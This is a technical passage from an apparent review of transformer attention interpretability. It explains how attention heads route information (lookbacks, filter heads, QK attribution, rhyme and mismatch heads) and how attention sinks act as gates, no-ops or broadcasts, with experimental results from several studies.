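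Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers in two steps, which they call lookbacks. While processing the story, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together with the mark for "first drink". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, their marks reach the final position, where a query built from them matches the key at "beer". This first lookback retrieves only the mark "first drink", which the second lookback uses to retrieve the word "beer".

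To test the second step, the researchers asked about Carla's cup, so that the correct answer was "coffee". In another version of the story, Carla acted first and filled her cup with tea. They copied the residual stream vector at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which neither story produces without intervention. The right answer in the tea story was the first drink, and the first drink in the coffee story is beer, so the copied vector carried a location, much as the attention patterns did when Wu and colleagues copied them between graphs.

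Another experiment tested whether the query and key have to match. The researchers replaced the vectors at the words for the people and containers with vectors from a story with their order reversed. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. When they let those vectors change too, the answer mostly stayed the same. This fits the proposal, because the marks at the drinks then change along with the marks from the question, so they still match.

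Sentences about who can see whom produced a similar result. If Bob can observe Carla's actions in a story, he should know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a story with this observation and inserted them into one without it. This worked at the sentence about observation between layers 10 and 23, and at the question after layer 31. In the layers between, it worked only when they inserted vectors at both places. They infer that in those layers the model matches information at the question to information at the sentence about observation. They are less sure what the model retrieves, but suspect that it is the mark of the person being observed.

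*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares attention more generally to the way computers address memory, since information at one position can direct attention to another. The belief stories fit this comparison well. They support the view that attention routes information, because the pointer affects which drink the model retrieves, and the model then simply outputs that drink.

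The evidence about individual heads is weaker than in GPT-2 small. Prakash and colleagues mostly patched whole residual stream vectors or selected parts of them. They linked these vectors to heads by checking which query and value matrices read from the relevant parts, but they didn't patch those heads' attention patterns. Their experiments show that location information controls the answer but don't identify a chain of heads that steer one another.

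The proposal held up on some changed prompts. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results on the same stories, and Qwen also did on stories with three people. But none of the three models could reliably answer questions about three-person stories that stated who could observe whom. The researchers could repeat only some of the experiments on BigToM, another set of belief stories. The pointer to the answer appeared in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, but in a quite different part of the vector. The model seems to use the same procedure on BigToM but represent the information differently.

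### Heads that filter a list

If a prompt lists several items and then asks for the fruit, some heads in Llama-70B attend from the last position to the fruit. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) call these filter heads. They saved the heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle.

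Patching one head at a time was often too weak to change the answer, partly because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a mask that selected which heads to patch together. It selected 79, fewer than 2% of the model's heads. Patching their queries made the model rank the fruit above every other item in the new list in 86.3% of cases. They had chosen the heads for producing this effect, so a fairer test is whether the same heads work for other conditions:

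| Condition | Success rate with the same 79 heads |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The heads, which were selected on objects, also work well on professions. They fail almost completely on rhymes, so they seem to use the meanings of words rather than their sounds.

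Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, to rule out the possibility that the queries contained a particular answer, such as "plum", and matched another fruit because it was similar. These queries still worked in 80% of cases. When the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" were added together, the model picked a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

After inserting the query for "fruit", they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, leaving the values in place. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. So the match between query and key determines which item the model reads, even when that match is wrong.

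To find out whether the model needs these heads, the researchers forced them to attend only to the marker that opens the text when acting at the last position. They identified a separate set of heads for each task and tested only prompts that the model normally answered correctly:

| Task | Heads changed | Accuracy | Accuracy after changing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
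| Choose it from labelled options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Choose the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Choose the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The remaining heads could not make up for the loss of the filter heads when the model had to choose an item. The model needed the filter heads much less when it had to count matches or determine whether there were any, so it must have had another way to find the answer.

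As with adding and subtracting, we could describe a change from "is it a fruit?" to "is it a vehicle?" as a new input or as a new operation. The condition is an input to the filter, but it is also a small function that returns true or false for each item.

One control experiment favours the first description. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word in a neutral text that contained no question. The model still answered 96.1% of the prompts correctly. The model must already represent what each word means, including whether it is a fruit, before it reaches the question. The query then only has to select the relevant property. On this reading, the heads route information using a more abstract pointer, which specifies a property instead of a place.

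The filter heads do part of the task's computation as well as carrying a result from one position to another, because the model finds the matching item by comparing the query with the keys. But the heads make the same kind of comparison whichever condition the prompt sets, and the study does not trace which earlier heads write that condition into the filter heads' queries.

### When the question comes first

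Sen Sharma and colleagues found stronger signs of different computations when they put the question before the list. The model was just as accurate (99.3%), but copying the filter heads' queries from one such prompt to another had almost no effect.

If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result at that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this stored result a flag. At the end, the model only has to find the flagged item. It can't do this if the question comes last, because it processes the list before the question.

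Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers replaced each item's vectors with those from a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but was 96.1% when it came last. In the second, they flagged a wrong item by giving every item vectors from a prompt with a different question, chosen so that only one item had matched the question in its own prompt. They also replaced the vectors at the last two positions with those from a prompt with yet another question. When they did this in an early layer, the model chose the flagged item, which was the wrong answer to both the original question and the inserted one. Flagging an item made almost no difference when the question came last.

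This is the best case for computation selection in these studies. With the same weights, the model answers the same question about the same items in one of two ways, depending on the prompt. It compares the items with the condition either while reading the list or at the end.

It is still not clear that attention determines which of the two methods the model uses. The rule that no position can attend to later text is built into the architecture and applies to every prompt. Putting the question first makes it available at the items, and the layers there may then compute the flags without any head switching them to a different operation. The two methods also overlap. When the researchers took the filter heads' queries from prompts with the question first and inserted them into prompts with the question last, the queries still worked in 39.8% of cases, so they can carry the condition even when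 the model relies mainly on flags.

A direct test would stop the items from attending to the question when the question comes first. If the filter heads then took over, that would show that access to the question controls which method the model uses. Erasing the flags is a similar test. It reduced accuracy by more than half, so the filter heads did not fully take over.

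## Tracing why a head attends where it does

Sen Sharma and colleagues showed that a filter head's query determines which item the head reads, but they did not identify what in the query makes it match a fruit. To find that out, researchers have to break queries and keys into interpretable parts. The best-known method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt at first skipped this step, because it holds every attention pattern fixed. Later methods included it, and their results suggest that heads respond to fairly abstract matches, such as two words that rhyme.

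### Graphs with frozen attention patterns

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which presents a method for drawing the computation behind one prediction as an attribution graph. Most of the graph's nodes are features, units that are active on few inputs and that people can often label, for example as "the name of an aunt or uncle". These features are the units of a second network, called a transcoder, which the researchers trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers with only a few units active at a time. Their largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

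When a transcoder replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes for each prompt they study, which makes the output match the original model's exactly. They warn that the same output could still come from a different mechanism, so they check their graphs by changing features in the original model.

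Each edge of the graph is a linear effect, the amount that one feature directly adds to another. To make these amounts well defined, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by at their values on that prompt. Everything between two features is then multiplication by constants, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment.

Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 4, a head gives its position an attention weight of 0.8, and the head's OV circuit passes half of the feature on to a later "say Sally" feature. The edge between the two features has a strength of 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. Suppose also that without the word "Aunt" earlier in the sentence, the attention weight would have been 0.1 and the edge's strength 0.2. "Aunt" is then responsible for 1.4 of the 1.6, but the graph has no edge from "Aunt" because it is computed with the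 attention weight fixed at 0.8.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continued with "Sally", the attribution graph contained strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally", which in an induction head would depend on the "Aunt" before it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

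Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. They also focused on case studies in which the attention patterns were not the interesting part, so their published graphs aren't evidence that attention only carries information between computations that happen elsewhere.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Their method, QK attribution, relies on the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors before it enters the softmax. If each vector is a sum of features, the product is a sum over pairs of features:

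score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_j)

Here f_i is a feature at the position that reads and a_i is its activation, while g_j and b_j are the same for the position it reads from. The activations depend on the prompt. The expression in brackets is one number for each pair of features, fixed after training. It is large when the head matches the two features. The full sum also has terms for constant offsets and for whatever the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to know which heads' scores to examine.

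One of their prompts asks for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. They found two groups of heads that can attend from the colour word to "banana". "Concordance" heads do so when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads do so when it doesn't.

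Suppose the colour feature has an activation of 2 and the "banana" feature has an activation of 3. The fixed number for the pair is 0.5 if the head treats them as a match and −0.5 otherwise. If the only other position has a score of 0, the softmax gives these weights:

| Colour | Head | Score for "banana" | Attention to "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | concordance | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0.95 |
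| yellow | discordance | 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3 | 0.05 |
| red | concordance | 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3 | 0.05 |
| red | discordance | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0.95 |

The concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to the answer "Yes", while the discordance heads activate a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No".

Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the prompt about yellow. They weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". A head's query affects only its attention pattern, so the change in attention was enough to reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. They suggest this may be because several concordance heads check different aspects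 of a statement, whereas a single discordance head can reject it.

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. With "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend from 23 to 5. With "18+6=23?", the discordance heads attend from 23 to 6. The query contains a feature for numbers that go up in fives, which matches 5 and clashes with 6. Again, there was no clear sign that the model works out the sum first.

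### Two heads that treat the same word differently

In the banana case, attention does more than fetch a word from the right place. The heads read "banana" in both versions of the question, and the colour determines whether the OV circuits of the concordance heads or the discordance heads act on it. Schug and colleagues described this arrangement, in which the prompt selects among fixed operations by giving one head more weight than another. The operations here are modest, though, because the QK circuits make the comparison, in the same way on every prompt, and the OV circuits mostly write one result or the other.

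A French example is stronger evidence for computation selection. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand* ("big"). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads connects features for "small" to features for "large", and that these heads attend partly because their queries contain features for "opposite". When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model answered *petit* or near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. The prompt thus determined whether the model reversed the word's meaning or roughly repeated it.

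*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a model trained to use few attention links converts "large" to "small". A small set of heads carries the information to the later position, and their OV circuits turn the features for "large" into features for "small", so these heads do more than copy. But both results come from individual prompts. A fuller test would transplant the pattern of an "opposite" head onto many other adjectives and check whether each one turns into its antonym.

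### What a score leaves out

QK attribution also gave a more detailed account of the Aunt Sally prompt. The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in between 3% and 10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, probably because the other heads otherwise compensated for the loss.

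A head may also respond to several matches at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", one match links "Mary" to the token that followed "Mary" earlier, and another links the names of aunts to each other. Each match adds to the attention score independently.

How much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of all the positions, because the softmax normalizes them together. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because something lowered the scores of the other names. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token. Kamath and colleagues can list such terms for any position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of word order, which should matter when a text mentions more than one aunt.

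Explaining an attention score in terms of features often leaves open where those features came from. For the World War II question, they found that heads attend to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They could only partly explain how 1945 acquires that feature, because their features failed to capture parts of the graph, which hid the inputs from other positions.

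### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

QK attribution depends on a large dictionary of features and inherits its errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid using a dictionary in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They choose a property, such as being a fruit, and collect keys that match the query on that property and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same where possible. For each query-key pair, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key to get a table of products. They then average the tables for the matching keys and subtract the average for the others.

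In the simple example below, the first entry of each vector represents the chosen property and the second represents something else. Each table is written as two rows separated by a slash.

| Query | Matching key | Other key | Table for match | Table for other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | −1, 1 / −1, 1 | 2, 0 / 2, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, −1 / −1, 1 | −1, −1 / 1, 1 | 2, 0 / −2, 0 |

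The average of the two differences is 2, 0 / 0, 0. Only the product of the two first entries remains, so the query and the key each represent the property in their first entry. In a real head the property may lie along any set of directions, which Lee and colleagues extract with a standard matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition. The rank is the number of directions needed to represent the property.

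They first tried the method on single attention heads trained on a task whose two relevant properties they had designed. It recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for both properties. When it didn't, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them.

They then applied it to filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using five categories such as fruits, animals and vehicles. Each category needed only one direction. This is partly a result of the method, because queries for fruit are all nearly the same vector, which leaves little for a second direction to describe. In a more informative test, the researchers took the key of an item in the requested category and the key of another item, and swapped only the parts along the five directions. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than with five random directions.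 Not all of it did, so the head must also use something that the five directions don't capture.

In a second task, each prompt stated which box held each of nine objects, such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", and then asked about one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the order or by the object's identity. The order cue is much like the marks that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs. Order took up two or three directions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order part or the identity part of the key between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

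Since a score is a sum, Lee and colleagues can also divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. The remainder is noticeable in their worked example. If the directions for order and identity overlap, the division depends on which part they remove first. With this method, researchers can find only the properties they thought to test.

Some conditions for attending may not break down into single directions. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update on this unfinished work, they report that they could not do so accurately with a reasonable number of pairs. Nearly all the useful pairs served induction, including induction on surnames and on syllables within words that start with C or K.

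### From rhymes to odd ones out

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for seeing what a head does across ordinary text, by displaying the examples on which the head attends most strongly. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam" to match, so this can't be ordinary induction.

QK attribution shows a match between a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in any induction head. The model predicts a line break after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a word with the same vowel sound. The head is routing information based on sound instead of spelling.

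Luger and colleagues found that another head, which selects the answer in multiple-choice questions, does similar work in dialogues and sentiment classification. Its QK circuit matches content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce such content. Its OV circuit always copies the content the head attends to. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is a single general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

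A head can also attend to what does not match. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of cases, a head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They traced this to the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the query and key matrices act on these vectors, the average is −0.47, while the average for countries and foreign cities is close to zero.

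The same head sometimes attends to words that look irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. The weight depended on the information that the earlier head had written at "a", which an attention map of the words alone would not show.

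These examples are better evidence that heads route information than that each head follows a stable rule. One early head in the same model attends between the two halves of years such as 1776, between the pieces of long words, and from one line break to another. The attributions for the years all looked consistent, with a "1" matching the three digits after it. But when Luger and colleagues tested the head on every year, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. There was no sign of that limit in the attention patterns or the attributions.

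### When one attention feature involves several heads

All these methods except the dictionary of features start from individual heads, which may be the wrong unit. In an MLP layer, a single neuron often helps represent many unrelated things, and each of those things involves many neurons. Similarly, an attention feature such as "find the matching name" might be spread over several heads, each of which also contributes to other features.

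Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features are spread across attention heads, using units that imitate an attention layer. Each unit detects something at one position and carries it to others, using a learned mixture of the attention patterns of the model's heads. When each unit could use only one head, reaching the same accuracy usually took two to four times as many active units, and the units more often linked words that seemed unrelated. The researchers took this as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads. It is not conclusive, because units that can combine heads have more ways to fit the data.

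They also found signs of sharing between layers. When they trained one dictionary on the values from heads in layers 4 and 10 together, it needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. They ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with a larger number of simpler units and reports that about a quarter of the learned units are spread over several heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that use units of this kind to show attention as separate nodes.

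Breaking up the weights instead of the activity gives more direct evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each matrix of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed on any input. In one layer, one piece of the query matrices and one piece of the key matrices together make heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head of that layer where it had been strong. Each of those heads has its own OV circuit, and there is weak evidence that different heads carry different information from the previous token.

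Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. They know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The shared piece for recent tokens doesn't meet this standard, because one of the heads involved puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and is easy to interpret alone.

Even without a confirmed case, the possibility affects how to interpret experiments on single heads. A head with a small output vector on some prompt may be supplying one part of a larger signal, so the small output alone does not show that the head plays no role there.

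## Heads that write almost nothing: attention sinks

A head's softmax weights sum to one, so it can't lower them all at once. Trained transformers can still gate a head by putting most of its attention on one position, called an attention sink. In a language model, the sink is usually the first position, which often holds a special marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on this marker on a typical prompt. The marker is the same for every text and can't attend to anything after it, so it holds no information about the prompt. Its value vectors are also very small, so a head that attends to it adds very little to the residual stream.

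These small values come from a position whose residual stream vector is unusually large. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are both much shorter than those of other tokens. An attention score is proportional to the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key would normally give a low score. The first token still gets a high score because its key points in much the same direction as later tokens' queries.

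### The gate inside the softmax

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink gives an ordinary head something very like a gate. We can split the head's weighted average of values into the sink's part and the rest:

A_sink v_sink + Σ_{j ≠ sink} A_j v_j

If the sink's value is close to zero, the first term disappears. The remaining weights sum to 1 − A_sink. Dividing each of them by this amount gives new weights Ã_j that sum to one, and the average becomes

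(1 − A_sink) × Σ_{j ≠ sink} Ã_j v_j

The sum is ordinary attention over every position except the sink. The factor in front of it is the implicit gate:

G = 1 − A_sink

Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 and two other tokens weights of 0.08 and 0.02. The gate is 0.1, and dividing the other two weights by it gives 0.8 and 0.2. If the two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), their weighted average is (0.8, 0.2), and the head writes a tenth of it, (0.08, 0.02). On another prompt, the weights might be 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18. The weighted average is still (0.8, 0.2), but the gate is now 0.9, so the head writes nine times as much.

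Fu and colleagues also show that this gate has the same sigmoid form as the one that designers built into Step 3.5 Flash:

G = σ(LSE − s_sink)

Here s_sink is the sink's score before the softmax, and LSE is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. Unlike the built-in gate, which has its own learned weights, the implicit gate depends on the same queries and keys that determine where the head attends, so a change to the gate can easily affect where the head attends, and vice versa.

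The formula assumes that the sink's value vector is zero, so it is only as accurate as that assumption. Fu and colleagues measured value vectors in several models with ordinary attention and found that those of the first token were consistently close to zero. Setting them to exactly zero barely reduced performance.

They also describe the attention layer as a natural mixture of experts, with the heads as experts and the sink as the router. The comparison fits only a "soft" mixture of experts, in which every expert runs, so the sink is not evidence that the layer skips computation.

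### A head active on code and dormant on prose

We can't determine from the algebra whether the gate changes from prompt to prompt. A head that gives the sink 90% of its attention on every text is only a weak head. An earlier study, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024), looked for heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others.

They started with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence is a start marker followed by a string of characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities they estimated from Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" continues with "a".

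Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with a single head and a single MLP layer. At a trigger, the head attends to the preceding character. At other characters, it attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. The researchers then set each part's output to zero:

| Part removed | Predictions after ordinary characters | Predictions after triggers |
|---|---|---|
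| MLP layer | close to random guessing | still much better than guessing |
| Attention head | unchanged | worse than guessing |

This is a very simple form of head gating, because the current character determines whether the head writes anything. It could also be called a choice between two learned operations, copying a character and predicting one from letter frequencies, but the sink accounts for only half of that choice. After a trigger, the MLP layer's letter-frequency prediction also has to be kept out of the result, and the sink doesn't do this. In their mathematical analysis, Guo and colleagues simply assume that the MLP layer adds nothing after a trigger.

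That analysis explains why training produces a sink. Suppose the MLP layer already predicts the next character well, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Training then moves the head's attention towards the position with the smallest value, which does the least harm. As attention to that position grows, its remaining value does more harm, so training shrinks that value further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. In a simplified version of the model with the sink's value held small and constant, they prove that the sink's score grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. Ten times as much training therefore adds about 1.15 to the score.

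The explanation depends on the softmax. In a test that replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which lets all the attention weights be zero, the model learned the task without forming a sink.

They also followed the training of OLMo-7B, a language model with public copies from many stages of training. In layer 24, the share of attention going to sinks rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, and the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits mutual reinforcement, although the measurements come from one short prompt.

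The evidence that a large model's heads can switch on and off comes from Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 puts most of its attention on the sink when the text comes from Wikipedia, but attends to other positions when the text is computer code from GitHub. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model's prediction error rose considerably on the GitHub text and hardly changed on the Wikipedia text.

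This head therefore passes the test for head gating, at least for two broad kinds of text. Guo and colleagues chose it because the condition that makes it active is easy to describe, and they report that many other heads also depend on context, but in less obvious ways. The comparison doesn't show what in a code file makes the head active, or whether it stays active at every token.

### What later work confirmed and revised

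Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B with a more precise condition. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector of any token and the start marker has the shortest. They compare the head to an if-else statement and call it a real-world case of the Bigram-Backcopy task. Unlike the Llama example, this one shows a gate opening and closing from one token to the next within the same text.

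The formula of Fu and colleagues turns the two states, active and dormant, into a scale. A head can also be half open.

Guo and colleagues treated a sink with a small value vector as the sign of a dormant head. A sink alone is weaker evidence, though it is all that many people see when they look at attention maps. A third study, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), shows that a sink can also appear in a head that is writing a great deal.

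If the sink in the earlier head with weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 has the value (5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output changes from (0.08, 0.02) to (4.58, 0.02). The attention map is identical, and the formula G = 1 − A_sink still gives 0.1, but the head now adds a large vector. Fesser and colleagues call the first case a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They call the second a broadcast, because every position that attends to the sink receives much the same vector.

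### Training a model to need each kind of sink

To study no-ops, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on a conditional damping task. Given a random vector, the head has to output zero if the vector points to one side of a fixed direction, and reproduce the vector otherwise. A head that is always off would fail half of the cases. In every run, the head learned to use a sink with a value close to zero.

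Sinks formed fastest when about half of the vectors required an output of zero, and more slowly when such vectors were rare or very common. A sink also formed when the head only had to shrink some vectors rather than output zero for them, and more shrinking produced a stronger sink.

In a closely related version of the task, the model had a spare first position to use as a sink. It had to leave some vectors unchanged, which requires the head to add nothing, and cancel out others, which requires the head to add their negative. Vectors of the first type gave the sink 99.3% of their attention and the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. The researchers then changed the sink's value or removed the attention to it:

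| Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 |
| An ordinary value put in its place | 0.500 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 |

In the third row, the head is closed because its attention weights fall on a value close to zero. The weights alone don't close it, since they would produce a large update if the value were large.

To study broadcasts, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to find one particular vector in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The model attends strongly to that vector's position, which becomes a sink, but the value vectors there are as long as those elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the sink's second-layer value with the sink's value from another sequence, every position changed in the same way, and the output closely matched what the other sequence's vector should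 have produced. Substituting an ordinary value changed the output just as much but didn't bring it closer to that target. Attention in this model therefore routes information from the sink, even though the sink looks like a place to dump unwanted attention.

The two tasks suggest two measurements. The first is the length of the sink's value compared with ordinary values. For a head that gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and writes a vector no longer than δ, the sink's value can be no longer than

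(δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value. With ε and δ both 0.1 and V_max equal to 1, the limit is 0.22. A head that concentrates on one position and writes almost nothing must therefore have a small value there.

The second measurement is the stable rank of the head's updates, which estimates how many separate directions they cover. If two positions receive the updates (2, 0) and (4, 0), the stable rank is 1 because both are multiples of one vector, whereas (2, 0) and (0, 2) give a stable rank of 2. A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank close to 1.

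### Both kinds in image models

Fesser and colleagues looked for these sinks in pretrained vision transformers, not pretrained language models. Like MLP-Mixer, a vision transformer keeps a vector for each patch of an image, but it also keeps one for the class token, an extra position that summarises the image. Every position can attend to every other, whereas in a language model the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to, so we can't assume sinks behave the same way in both.

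In DINOv2-Giant, one of these models, the sinks fell into two groups. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, as expected of no-ops. Those in deeper layers mostly had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1, as expected of broadcasts. In a smaller version of the model, some heads formed a sink on nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never did.

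The researchers then changed sink values and attention patterns and measured how much the vectors for the image patches changed in the last layer:

| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the sink's value from another image | little effect | fairly small effect |
| Insert an ordinary value | large effect | large effect |
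| Remove attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The first row confirms that the two groups do different things. The second row is more surprising, because swapping in a sink value from a different image should be disruptive if broadcast sinks spread information about the image. Fesser and colleagues conclude that these sinks add largely the same thing for every image. Such a head adds something close to a constant, which later layers depend on. It is not closed, but it routes little information about the input.

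### What happens when designers add gates or registers

If heads use no-op sinks because they lack a gate, giving them one should make the sinks unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues trained four vision transformers from scratch to test this. One had a gate on the output of its attention heads. Another had a separate pathway that pools all positions into one vector and returns it to each of them, together with a penalty that discouraged the attention layers from adding the same vector everywhere. A third model had both. The researchers counted sinks across 368 heads per image:

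| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| With gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| With pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| With all three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

No-op sinks disappeared in the gated model, as predicted, but the ordinary model had only one for every four images. The count also depends on the definition. Here a sink is a position that receives at least half the attention of at least 90% of the other positions. When Fesser and colleagues raised the 90% to 100%, the ordinary model had hardly any no-op sinks, so the gate had few to remove. The large increase in broadcast sinks appeared under every definition they tried.

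Each model was trained only once, and the two models with the pathway also started with different settings for how strongly each layer contributes, so the results only weakly support the idea that explicit gates replace no-op sinks. They are better evidence that removing one kind of sink can increase the other. Accuracy doesn't follow the number of sinks, since the model with the fewest broadcast sinks was the least accurate.

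Registers are extra positions that designers add to a vision transformer as working space and discard at the end. In a version of DINOv2-Giant with four registers, the registers received most of the attention that had gone to patches and the class token. Most sinks at registers were no-ops, and a smaller group were broadcasts. Registers therefore change where sinks form without removing the need for them.

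### Do sinks limit mixing instead?

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for sinks. Every attention layer mixes the contents of different positions, and too much mixing over many layers makes the vectors at those positions so similar that later layers can't tell them apart. Attending to the first token reduces how much the rest of the text is mixed.

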